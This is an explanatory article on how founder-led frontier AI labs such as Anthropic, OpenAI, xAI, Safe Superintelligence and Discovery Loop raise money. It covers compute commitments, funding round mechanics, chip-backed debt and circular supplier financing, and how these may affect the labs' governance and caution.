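# Who funds founder-led frontier AI startups, and what it means for their governance

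## Why do frontier AI startups need so much outside money?

A frontier AI lab develops AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Google and Meta fund their labs with profits from older businesses. The startups started without such profits, so they raise money from outsiders. The best known is OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes Claude. Elon Musk founded xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. Some younger labs have raised large sums mainly on a founder's reputation. They include Safe Superintelligence, started by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Thinking Machines Lab, started by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati.

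The backers include venture capital firms, chip makers, cloud providers, Gulf state funds and Asian conglomerates. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether this money pushes labs towards caution or towards speed. The answer depends a good deal on what the money is for and what the backers get in return.

### Where the money goes

Most of the outside money goes on compute, meaning chips and the data-centre capacity around them. A lab needs compute to train a new model, which can occupy many thousands of chips for months, and then to run the finished model for customers. Only running the model brings in revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts Anthropic's cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion, and its computing and infrastructure costs for developing future models at $9.7 billion. (An S-1 is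 the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public.) The $9.7 billion probably includes some research spending other than compute, because the two figures total $12.1 billion, more than twice the $5.6 billion compute bill that *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives for the second quarter. Even with a generous allowance for that other spending, Anthropic spends far more on developing the next model than on running the current one.

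Labs mostly rent their computing capacity, so their rent covers buildings and electricity. Anthropic is now moving some of its computing to dedicated sites under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct. According to Forlini, partner firms find the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic leases the compute from them under five-year leases totaling $125.2 billion in rent before interest. Staff are the other big expense, and labs pay them partly in shares.

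Labs spend before they earn because they have to reserve computing capacity long before they know how much revenue it will bring in. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company loses customers to competitors if it reserves too little, but revenue could fall short of the bills if it reserves too much, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said Anthropic plans around a pessimistic case, near the 10th percentile of the growth it thinks possible.

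Waiting to secure compute is also expensive. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, even though revenue rose by almost half. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the swing mainly to $5.0 billion of compute that Anthropic rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts. Another $2.0 billion was a non-cash expense for a programme that matches donations. A lab that expects to grow therefore has a strong reason to sign long contracts early.

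Anthropic has committed to spend far more on computing than its customers have committed to spend with it. Kahn found that about 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, while by October Anthropic had committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing.

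### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments run from $417 billion to more than $900 billion. The totals cover different contracts on different dates, and none is obviously wrong. The lowest comes from the S-1 that Anthropic published on 26 October 2026. Forlini describes it as a set of compute deals, and Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, describe it more precisely as future leases. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, repeats a figure of $517 billion from a September report in The Information, a technology news site. It is probably the same tally as the $518 billion in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled* (2026), which drew on a confidential draft of the prospectus. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz worked through the October document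 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and reached a rounded estimate of about $800 billion.

| Total for Anthropic | Date (2026) | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | 26 October | Leases on compute and infrastructure that start in 2026 or 2027 and last 1 to 20 years. A further $125–150 billion starts between 2028 and 2031 (Forlini) |
| $517–518 billion | September | Planned spending with six suppliers over about a decade, including deals Anthropic can cancel (Reuters) |
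| Up to $750 billion | 26 October | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus leases on chips (Kahn) |
| Roughly $800 billion | 28 October | One reader's rounded total for all compute commitments (Mowshowitz) |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | All purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with payments running to 2045 (EconoTimes) |

The last row is the most recent and complete. Part of the increase since September is new business. In the September draft, Anthropic owed Microsoft at least $31.4 billion; by early November, it owed $44.9 billion.

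The totals also combine firm obligations with commitments that are closer to options. Reuters lists the amounts by supplier: $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for equipment leases related to the chip company Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for xAI and about $20 billion for the chip maker AMD. These add up to $518.2 billion. The first four make up $413.7 billion of that, which matches the roughly 80% that Anthropic told investors it either cannot cancel or must pay for regardless of use. Anthropic wrote of its Google commitment, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." It can drop most of the xAI capacity with 90 days' notice.

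Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line on 30 September 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its $900.9 billion in commitments is about six times that. Revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in close to the $70.7 billion due in the first twelve months. EconoTimes puts the total due before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion, which leaves an average of nearly $120 billion a year from late 2027 onwards, an amount Anthropic can pay only if it keeps growing.

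Anthropic has so far used up little of the money investors gave it. Mowshowitz calculates from the October filing that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. The Associated Press puts the net loss for the nine months at $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge related to financing agreements. The money therefore seems to serve more as a reserve that lets suppliers sign ten-year contracts with a young company than as a subsidy for past losses. Anthropic added to the reserve in November 2026, when its initial public offering raised more than $100 billion, according to press reports cited in Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*.

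OpenAI is in a tighter position. It had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). For 2026, Dina reports, it expects revenue of about $35 billion and expects to spend $45 billion more than the business brings in. It forecasts another $40 billion shortfall in 2027, assuming that revenue triples to $105 billion. That assumption looks optimistic. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reported annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months before and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Annualised revenue is partly a projection, because OpenAI extends recent usage over a full year.

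OpenAI's commitments are also large, and estimates vary. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a July report of more than $665 billion in contracts for chips and data centres. *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (Radar Digital, 2026) puts the total at $750 billion through 2030. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) gives a higher figure, $856 billion, but that is OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, not a sum of signed contracts. If the $750 billion figure is right, OpenAI has committed far more by 2030 than Anthropic's $451.6 billion, on lower revenue.

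OpenAI is private and does not have to publish its cash balance, so outsiders have to infer its cash position from what it raises. Deutscher reports that it raised $122 billion in March and then, in early November, the first $11 billion of a planned $20 billion. By December, OpenAI had not closed the rest and had given investors more time.

### Shares, valuations and boards

A company raises money by selling shares. Each share is a part of the company's ownership, usually with a claim on profits and a vote. Founders and staff normally hold common shares. Investors in a private company usually insist on preferred shares, whose holders get their money back first if the company is sold or liquidated. Preferred shares often come with extra rights, such as a veto over certain decisions.

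The price of a share implies a value for the whole company. The pre-money valuation is what buyer and seller agree the company is worth without the new investment, and the post-money valuation is that amount plus the investment.

Suppose a company has 800 million shares, and its founder owns 240 million of them (30%). Investors agree that it is worth $8 billion, or $10 a share, and put in $2 billion in exchange for 200 million new shares. There are now a billion shares, and the post-money valuation is $10 billion. The new investors own 20%. The founder's 240 million shares are still worth $2.4 billion, but they now make up 24% of the company. This is called dilution. In general, if a company worth V raises an amount I, the new investors own I / (V + I) of it, and everyone else's percentage is multiplied by V / (V + I). Dilution compounds, so after five rounds like this one, the founder would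 own just under 10%.

The preference matters if the invented company does badly. Suppose a buyer later pays only $3 billion for it. A 20% stake would be worth $600 million, but holders of ordinary preferred shares can instead take back their $2 billion first, leaving $1 billion for everybody else.

The higher a startup's valuation, the less ownership it gives up to raise a given sum. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. The investors in that round got less than 7% of the company. A founder who owned 30% before the round would have owned about 28% after it.

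Shareholders elect a board of directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive and approve the largest decisions. Directors owe the company a duty of care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means not putting their own interests first. In an ordinary company in Delaware, where most large US startups incorporate, these duties broadly mean working for the financial benefit of shareholders.

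OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors are legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into the company's charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The law permits directors to give up some profit for such a purpose but leaves the balance largely to them.

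### How funding could affect safety

Investors could affect how carefully a lab works by three routes, and an investor who is strong on one may be weak on another.

Investors' most visible form of influence is a formal say through votes, board seats and vetoes, but a large investment doesn't necessarily bring one. Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold a class of shares with no vote except where the law requires one, so a company can put billions into Anthropic and have no vote on who sits on its board.

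An investor or supplier that a lab cannot do without has influence over it, even without voting rights. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and they also supply its computing, buy its products and build rival models. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic must pay the three companies at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Commitments that large also give the suppliers a stake in Anthropic's survival, but Anthropic warns investors that the suppliers could curtail its compute or raise the price. OpenAI's dependence is more ordinary, because a company that burns $45 billion in a year has to keep asking investors for more money, which they can refuse to provide.

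A high valuation can also influence a lab's decisions, because managers know that investors who bought at that price are betting on very high future earnings. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Dina. That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, a price that makes sense only if revenue and profit grow a great deal. A lab that needs so much growth gives up revenue whenever it holds a model back for more testing, even if its shareholders say nothing. But it would also lose a great deal if an accident frightened customers away.

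## How is a multibillion-dollar funding round put together?

A company raising money first decides how much it needs and roughly what valuation it hopes for. Investors then normally submit terms, and a lead investor negotiates the valuation with the company (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*). The other investors mostly accept what the lead has agreed. The lead usually invests a large sum and examines the company's accounts most closely, so its willingness to pay a given price reassures investors who have done less work.

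The company and investors set out the main terms in a term sheet, which is mostly non-binding. Lawyers then draft binding purchase agreements. At the closing, the investors pay and the company issues their shares. Large rounds often have several closings, so that the company can take money from the investors it has already found instead of waiting for the rest. An investor can also commit a sum and pay it in instalments, called tranches, some due on fixed dates and others only if the company meets a condition.

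The largest AI rounds rely heavily on strategic investors, companies that also sell to the lab, buy from it or work with it. A big chip maker or cloud provider can invest far more than a venture firm, and it expects to earn from the lab's business as well as from its shares in the lab. A lab may therefore agree terms with these companies first and then seek the rest from financial investors, who want only a return on their shares.

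### OpenAI's $122 billion

In late January 2026, Amazon was discussing an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI, as part of a round that might reach $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon in Talks to Invest $50 Billion in OpenAI, Expand Ties* (2026). The talks also covered a bigger contract for Amazon to sell OpenAI computing power. OpenAI announced the round on 27 February in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), with $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. Amazon promised $50 billion, while Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank promised $30 billion each.

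Commercial deals came with the money. OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, as Amazon announced the same day. It also secured five gigawatts on Nvidia systems, three for running models and two for training them. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

OpenAI spent the next month filling the round. On 31 March, OpenAI (2026) announced that the round had closed at $122 billion, with a post-money valuation of $852 billion. It named SoftBank as co-lead alongside the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, D. E. Shaw Ventures, TPG, accounts advised by T. Rowe Price, and MGX, a state-backed fund from Abu Dhabi. The pre-money valuation, $852 billion less the $122 billion raised, was the same $730 billion as in February. The financial co-leads therefore did not change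 the price after the first announcement, though they may have agreed to it privately beforehand.

Microsoft and nineteen other institutions also took part, including Fidelity, Sequoia Capital and Singapore's state investor Temasek. Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026) puts the institutions' share at $7 billion and sales to individuals at about $3 billion. Adding the original $110 billion gives $120 billion, which leaves $2 billion of the round unexplained. Three companies supplied 90% of the total. Two of them, Amazon and Nvidia, sell computing to OpenAI and together supplied two thirds of the total.

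OpenAI described the $122 billion as "committed capital", and it had not yet received most of it.

| Investor | Promised | Due around the end of March | Due later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion | $35 billion, on a milestone or a US stock-market listing, or earlier if Amazon chose |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion on 1 July and $10 billion on 1 October |
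| SoftBank | $30 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion on 1 July and $10 billion on 1 October |
| All others | About $12 billion | About $12 billion | None reported |
| Total | About $122 billion | About $47 billion | $75 billion |

The later dates come from Axios. The March figures for Nvidia and SoftBank are their total commitments minus the later instalments, and the table assumes that the smaller investors paid at once. On that basis, OpenAI had received about $47 billion in new cash by the start of April, or 39% of the $122 billion round, but its post-money valuation included the full amount. If Amazon had never paid its last $35 billion, the same share price would have implied a valuation of $817 billion.

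When OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, its backers pledged $1 billion, but by 2019 they had contributed only around $130 million, according to Founded's *Backed by Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, the $110B deal*. The 2026 investors signed contracts, which makes a similar shortfall much less likely, but they may still be able to withhold money if the contracts' conditions aren't met.

### What released Amazon's last $35 billion

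As far as Axios reported, Nvidia's and SoftBank's later instalments depended only on the date. If both companies paid on schedule, OpenAI received their last payments on 1 October.

Amazon's terms, which it disclosed to shareholders in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), were more complicated. It could buy any of the remaining $35 billion of shares at any time, but had to buy them all once OpenAI met certain milestones or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. The commitment would lapse if neither had happened by the end of 2028 and Amazon had not chosen to buy. Amazon sounded more definite in its press release, where it promised the $35 billion "in the coming months when certain conditions are met".

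Amazon and OpenAI blacked out the definition of the milestone, so nobody outside the two companies can check it. Amazon would have had five business days to pay once the milestone was met, according to Climateer Invest (2026), which reposted an article on the filings. The companies also withheld the list of events that would end the obligation, according to another repost, Hall of Technologie's *Filings* (2026).

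Amazon paid the last $35 billion of its $50 billion investment in OpenAI without waiting for OpenAI to list. Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*, calculated from Amazon's next quarterly report that it paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $21.3 billion in July. Amazon did not explain in that report what had released the money, and the best available explanation is second-hand. According to 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026), a machine-written Chinese summary of a Financial Times story, the two triggers were a listing and a major technical breakthrough, and OpenAI had achieved neither. Amazon chose to pay early, after OpenAI had renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft in April.

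Microsoft had been OpenAI's main cloud provider, with a right of first refusal on its computing. In October 2025 it gave up that right in exchange for OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, as Hall of Technologie recounts. Microsoft still considered legal action over OpenAI's partnership with Amazon, which it thought might breach its remaining contract terms. The April deal cleared the way for Amazon's cloud business to serve OpenAI, and people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Amazon agreed to pay in full only then.

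If that account is right, the payment depended in practice on a rival supplier's consent. The formal conditions still gave OpenAI a reason to list its shares or make a breakthrough sooner, because either would bring in $35 billion, and neither condition, as reported, had anything to do with safety. Amazon weakened that incentive by paying before OpenAI had done either.

### The autumn round

By September OpenAI was seeking more money. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said it would not list its shares in 2026, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reported early talks about a private round at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more. The company soon aimed higher, seeking $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It wanted to close the round before Anthropic went public, because the two labs draw on many of the same investors.

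This time OpenAI skipped the step in which a lead investor negotiates the price. Stanciuc reported on 5 October that it had presented $1.4 trillion as a fixed price and had chosen no lead. It was talking to a group of funds from the United Arab Emirates, including MGX, about as much as $10 billion, and to the asset manager BlackRock. Investors could still decide how much to buy at a fixed price. OpenAI lowered the price to $1.25 trillion within about three weeks. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that it then cut the target to about $20 billion, after some investors had reduced their commitments during a fall in AI stocks.

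Investors wired $11 billion to OpenAI at the first closing on 6 November. A week later, a post carried in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put the total at $15 billion, citing CNBC. The higher figure may include money that investors had promised but not yet paid. At the start of December, the Financial Times still put the total at about $11 billion, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026). A financial adviser told the newspaper that not one wealthy client had shown interest, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

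The backers' identities are less certain than the total. Deutscher noted that Bloomberg's sources for the $11 billion did not name the investors who had sent it. At the end of October, the likely investors were the Emirati funds, which would probably contribute the most, along with Founders Fund, Coatue, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. Microsoft was a possibility. BlackRock, the University of California's endowment and Thrive Capital had been in talks earlier that month but may not have invested.

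Even so, the autumn round was not a failure in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, pointed out that its valuation was nearly 50% higher than in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). At the new price, Amazon's $50 billion of shares would be worth a little over $70 billion on paper. Investors objected mainly to the valuation, and then to OpenAI's need for cash, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). The $11 billion covers only about three months of the $45 billion shortfall that OpenAI expects for 2026.

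The mix of investors probably made this round harder to sell, because a lab that has already taken its suppliers' money has to persuade investors who care more about the price. In March, Amazon and Nvidia could expect to get some of their money back through sales to OpenAI, so they could tolerate a high share price better than a fund could. Most of the investors reported in the autumn are funds, which lose money if they overpay. The Emirati investors are a partial exception, since their deal would give OpenAI an option to lease computing capacity in the region.

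### How small investors get in

A few years ago, an ordinary investor could not easily buy into a company like OpenAI before it went public. OpenAI has since opened two official routes. In March it sold $3 billion of shares to individual clients of three large banks, and the investment firm ARK Invest agreed to put OpenAI shares into several exchange-traded funds, which anyone with a brokerage account can buy. OpenAI planned to offer shares to wealthy individuals again after the first closing of the autumn round, at the same $1.25 trillion valuation as the big investors.

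The less official route is a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up for a single deal. Suppose an organiser finds 400 people who will each put in $25,000. The vehicle collects the $10 million and uses what remains after fees to buy shares in the lab, either from an existing shareholder or in a funding round. The vehicle owns those shares, and the 400 people own stakes in the vehicle. The organiser deals with the lab, casts any votes that come with the shares, and typically keeps part of the profit.

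The lab's shareholder register then lists one name instead of 400 investors, which suits some companies. A US company above a modest size generally has to start publishing regular financial reports once a class of its shares has 2,000 holders, or 500 who don't meet certain tests, mostly of wealth or income. A vehicle normally counts as one holder, unless its main purpose is to get around the rule. Pooling also means the company doesn't have to send documents to hundreds of people with tiny stakes and collect their signatures.

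The same arrangement can hide who the investors are. The organiser should check their identities but does not have to publish them, and the lab may never ask. One vehicle can also own part of another. An investor at the bottom of three layers pays three sets of fees and may struggle to confirm that the top vehicle owns any shares, and the lab may not know that this investor exists. Labs often reserve the right to approve sales of their shares, but selling an interest in the vehicle does not transfer the shares themselves, so the lab may not hear about it unless its contracts also cover such sales.

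These investors hardly affect who controls a lab, because they have little or no say even as a group. They matter more to anyone trying to trace foreign or otherwise sensitive money, since a large investor could invest through the same layers as a small one.

### How xAI borrowed against chips

A special-purpose vehicle can also borrow. In January 2026, Elon Musk's xAI completed a $20 billion round, $5 billion above its original target. Its backers included Nvidia, the network-equipment maker Cisco, Valor Equity Partners, Fidelity, MGX and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) reports that xAI did not publish how much each investor put in or how much of the total was debt.

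Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Raises $20 Bn in Series E Round* (2026) summarises the plan for the round, which Bloomberg had reported earlier. Investors would buy about $7.5 billion of shares, and a special-purpose vehicle would borrow up to $12.5 billion. The vehicle would use the loan to buy Nvidia processors, rent them to xAI for five years, and repay the lenders from the rent.

The vehicle borrows the money and owns the chips, and xAI rents them. If xAI stopped paying, the lenders could take the chips through the vehicle and sell them or rent them to someone else. They could not normally go after xAI's other property, because they lent against the chips and not to the company. The vehicle could still claim unpaid rent from xAI like any other creditor, and a guarantee from xAI would shift more of the risk back to the company.

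As a hypothetical example, suppose the vehicle borrows the full $12.5 billion and repays it evenly, so that after two years it owes $7.5 billion. If xAI then stops paying and the used chips sell for 40% of their original price, or $5 billion, the vehicle is $2.5 billion short. Any shareholders in the vehicle would lose their money first, and the lenders would lose the rest.

The lenders have reason to worry about resale prices. Chips lose value when a better generation arrives, and xAI is most likely to default when demand for AI computing is weak, which is also when used chips would sell badly. The rent has to compensate the lenders for that risk, so this kind of loan probably costs more than one to a company with strong credit.

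This structure appeals to founders because it helps them keep control. If the plan went ahead as reported, xAI sold only $7.5 billion of shares in a "$20 billion" round, so Musk and the other shareholders gave up much less of the company than the headline implied. Lenders also don't elect directors. But the company owes rent whether or not it has a product ready. Repaying $12.5 billion over five years takes about $210 million a month before interest, and xAI was then burning roughly $1 billion a month. A lab with bills like that loses more from a delayed release than one that raised the same sum by selling shares, because shareholders don't need monthly payments.

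### When the supplier is also the investor

Nvidia planned to invest up to $2 billion in the xAI round, and the vehicle would spend borrowed money on Nvidia's processors. People call it circular financing when a supplier's money comes back to it as sales.

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and a gross profit of $7 billion. Its cash falls by $3 billion, the cost of making the chips. It also owns shares for which it nominally paid $10 billion, but which it has in effect bought with chips. The lab gets the chips without spending its other cash, but its existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of the lab because it issued new shares.

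Nvidia once planned something close to this with OpenAI, on a far larger scale. According to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026), the two companies signed a letter of intent in September 2025 under which Nvidia "intends" to invest "up to" $100 billion. Nvidia would pay in stages as OpenAI brought ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems into use, starting in the second half of 2026. Much of the press treated the $100 billion as a finished deal, but within weeks Nvidia warned its investors that it might never sign a binding agreement. In December its finance chief, Colette Kress, confirmed that it had not signed one and said that it had left the deal out of its $500 billion forecast of data-centre bookings.

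Talks stalled in January 2026, when some people inside Nvidia had doubts about OpenAI's business model. The following month Nvidia committed $30 billion as part of the $110 billion announcement. In March its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the original $100 billion was "probably not in the cards", partly because OpenAI was preparing to go public. He said the $30 billion was likely to be Nvidia's last investment in OpenAI before it did.

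The terms changed as well as the amount. Under the first plan, OpenAI could get the next instalment only by bringing more Nvidia systems into use, so a slower build-out would have meant less investment. The $30 billion came without that condition. OpenAI did commit to a large amount of Nvidia capacity at the same time, so much of the money may go back to Nvidia anyway. But Nvidia's investment no longer gives OpenAI a reason to build faster, which is an improvement for anyone who worries about speed.

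Critics usually object that circular financing inflates demand. When a chip maker pays for an AI lab's purchases of its chips, the resulting sales are poor evidence of what the lab could afford on its own. Stock-market investors may nonetheless value the chip maker on those sales, while other investors take its investment in the lab as a sign that the lab is sound. The arrangement also concentrates risk, because if the lab fails, the chip maker loses both a customer and its investment.

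Defenders answer that this is ordinary supplier finance. Car makers lend to car buyers, and heavy equipment makers have long helped customers pay, yet nobody concludes that their products are unwanted. A supplier also understands its product and its customer better than most banks. The chips are real, and people pay to use the models that run on them.

Nvidia's investment in OpenAI is only partly like a car maker financing its customers' purchases. A car maker normally lends, so it has a claim on the buyer and can repossess the car. Nvidia bought shares, so OpenAI never has to repay the money, and in a bankruptcy shareholders are paid after every lender. Nvidia therefore has more to lose if it has misjudged OpenAI, but OpenAI can buy chips without showing that it will ever earn enough to pay for them.

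OpenAI forecasts that customers will cover a little under half of its spending in 2026, which suggests that its demand for chips and data centres depends partly on investors. Suppliers can't be paying for most of its plans, though. Amazon and Nvidia put in $80 billion between them, about an eighth of the more than $665 billion in chip and data-centre contracts that OpenAI had reportedly signed by July. The rest has to come from customers, lenders and other investors. The charge that suppliers are manufacturing OpenAI's demand therefore looks exaggerated, although their money may have helped persuade others to invest. Early sales to a lab that a supplier has funded are still weak evidence of what the lab can pay for later.

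## What does a famous founder change?

Unlike OpenAI, the youngest labs have little or no revenue for investors to consider when judging their price, yet some have raised billions of dollars. The newest example is Discovery Loop. Jeff Dean, who joined Google in 1999 and became its chief scientist, left in August 2026 to found it with three other Google veterans, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le (Reuters, 2026). By 2 December they had raised $1.2 billion in a seed round, a startup's first substantial sale of shares, which usually raises a few million dollars.

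Two venture firms, Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures, led the round. Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital and Google's parent company, Alphabet, joined them. Alphabet now owns part of a company run by its former staff. More than 200 individuals also invested, as Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, and the Nobel-winning biochemist Jennifer Doudna.

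Discovery Loop wants to automate research. Its AI agents propose an experiment, run it, study the result and try again, starting with the company's own work on machine learning. Dean wrote that the agents had completed more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops" and that a few companies had seen early results. He did not announce a product or a valuation. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Business Insider report of talks in August at a valuation of around $10 billion. If the final valuation was similar, it came to more than $230 million for each of the company's 43 employees.

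### What investors get for their money

Investors who back a famous founder mostly get a team of researchers. Few researchers have led work on a frontier model, and the largest companies compete hard for them. Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in some cases billions (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*). Compared with those offers, $10 billion for a team with several such researchers looks less strange.

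A famous founder also finds it easier to hire other famous people. Discovery Loop received thousands of job applications within a day of launching, and its founders held more than 400 interviews before they had an office. Three of its staff hold the ACM Prize in Computing, one of the field's main awards.

Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures made the financial argument in 2025, when Mira Murati was raising the first money for Thinking Machines Lab: investors can win enormously and may not lose much. Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals*, quotes him as assuming that a company like Microsoft would pay a billion or two just to acquire the team. Investors with preferred shares would then get their money back, and until then they were "buying an option in the next Meta, the next Google".

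In an invented example, investors put $2 billion into a lab at a post-money valuation of $12 billion, so they own a sixth of it, and later rounds dilute them to a twelfth. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody buys the team for just enough to repay them. If the lab instead becomes worth $300 billion, their stake is worth $25 billion. They need only a 4% chance of that to break even on average, even if they lose everything in the remaining 46% of cases.

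Venture funds also fear missing out, which is fairly rational because a typical fund makes most of its profit on a handful of investments. If it backs a lab that fails, it loses its investment, but if it turns down the next OpenAI, it may miss a gain a hundred times as large. A fund that insists on a lower price or a stronger board seat risks losing the deal to one that doesn't.

Butler's floor has proved weaker than he assumed, because a rival can hire the people without buying the company. Meta recruited Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence (SSI), in 2025, after SSI reportedly declined Meta's offer to buy the company. OpenAI hired several of Murati's colleagues in January 2026. Neither move gave the startups' investors their money back.

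Sceptics think these prices reflect reputation more than evidence, and SSI's early history supports this view. It was worth $5 billion in September 2024, when it had ten employees, and $32 billion the following April, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). It released no product in between and kept its research secret. Discovery Loop's claims are also hard to check. Dean wrote that its productivity per person is at least ten times what his staff have seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics", but he did not name them.

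The people vouching for these founders also belong to a small circle. LeCun, who invested in Discovery Loop, has his own startup, AMI Labs, which works on AI models of how the physical world behaves. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, four months after its founding. Vinyals, one of Discovery Loop's founders, has joined LeCun's new venture fund. LeCun and Hinton can judge Dean's abilities better than almost anyone, so their investments are some evidence, though more about Dean and his colleagues than about what they have built since August.

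It is still reasonable to invest in a founder with a strong record. Ilya Sutskever, SSI's founder, helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the modern AI boom in 2012, and later led research at OpenAI. But for most of that time he had large teams and a rich company's computers. Success in those conditions doesn't show that a new lab will succeed, and it is even weaker evidence about whether the lab will be careful.

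### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab

| | Discovery Loop | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest funding | $1.2 billion (December 2026) | A reported $5 billion from Nvidia (July 2026) | About $2 billion (mid-2025) and an undisclosed sum from Nvidia (March 2026); seeking $5–6 billion more |
| Valuation | Undisclosed; about $10 billion in August talks | $32 billion in April 2025; no later price published | About $12 billion in 2025; now seeking at least $40 billion |
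| Main backers | Radical, Khosla, Alphabet | Greenoaks, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Alphabet, Nvidia | Andreessen Horowitz, Accel, Nvidia, AMD |
| Product | None announced | None announced by late August 2026 | A tool for customising models, and its own Inkling models |
| Safety commitments | None in the funding announcement | A general promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities | Testing before release; a detailed framework still to come |
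| Founder's special votes | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Murati can reportedly outvote the rest of the board |

Sutskever founded SSI in June 2024 with Gross and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI colleague. Its only stated goal was to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people that would not endanger them. The founders said their business model would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Sutskever later said SSI might release nothing until it found a fundamentally better way to make powerful models safe and controllable.

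In July 2026 SSI announced a "substantial" investment from Nvidia that would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. SSI then had no revenue and no plans to sell anything soon, as Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. Nvidia invested after a rare look at SSI's research, so it had more evidence than Sutskever's reputation. It also gained a customer, since SSI had until then relied mainly on Google's chips.

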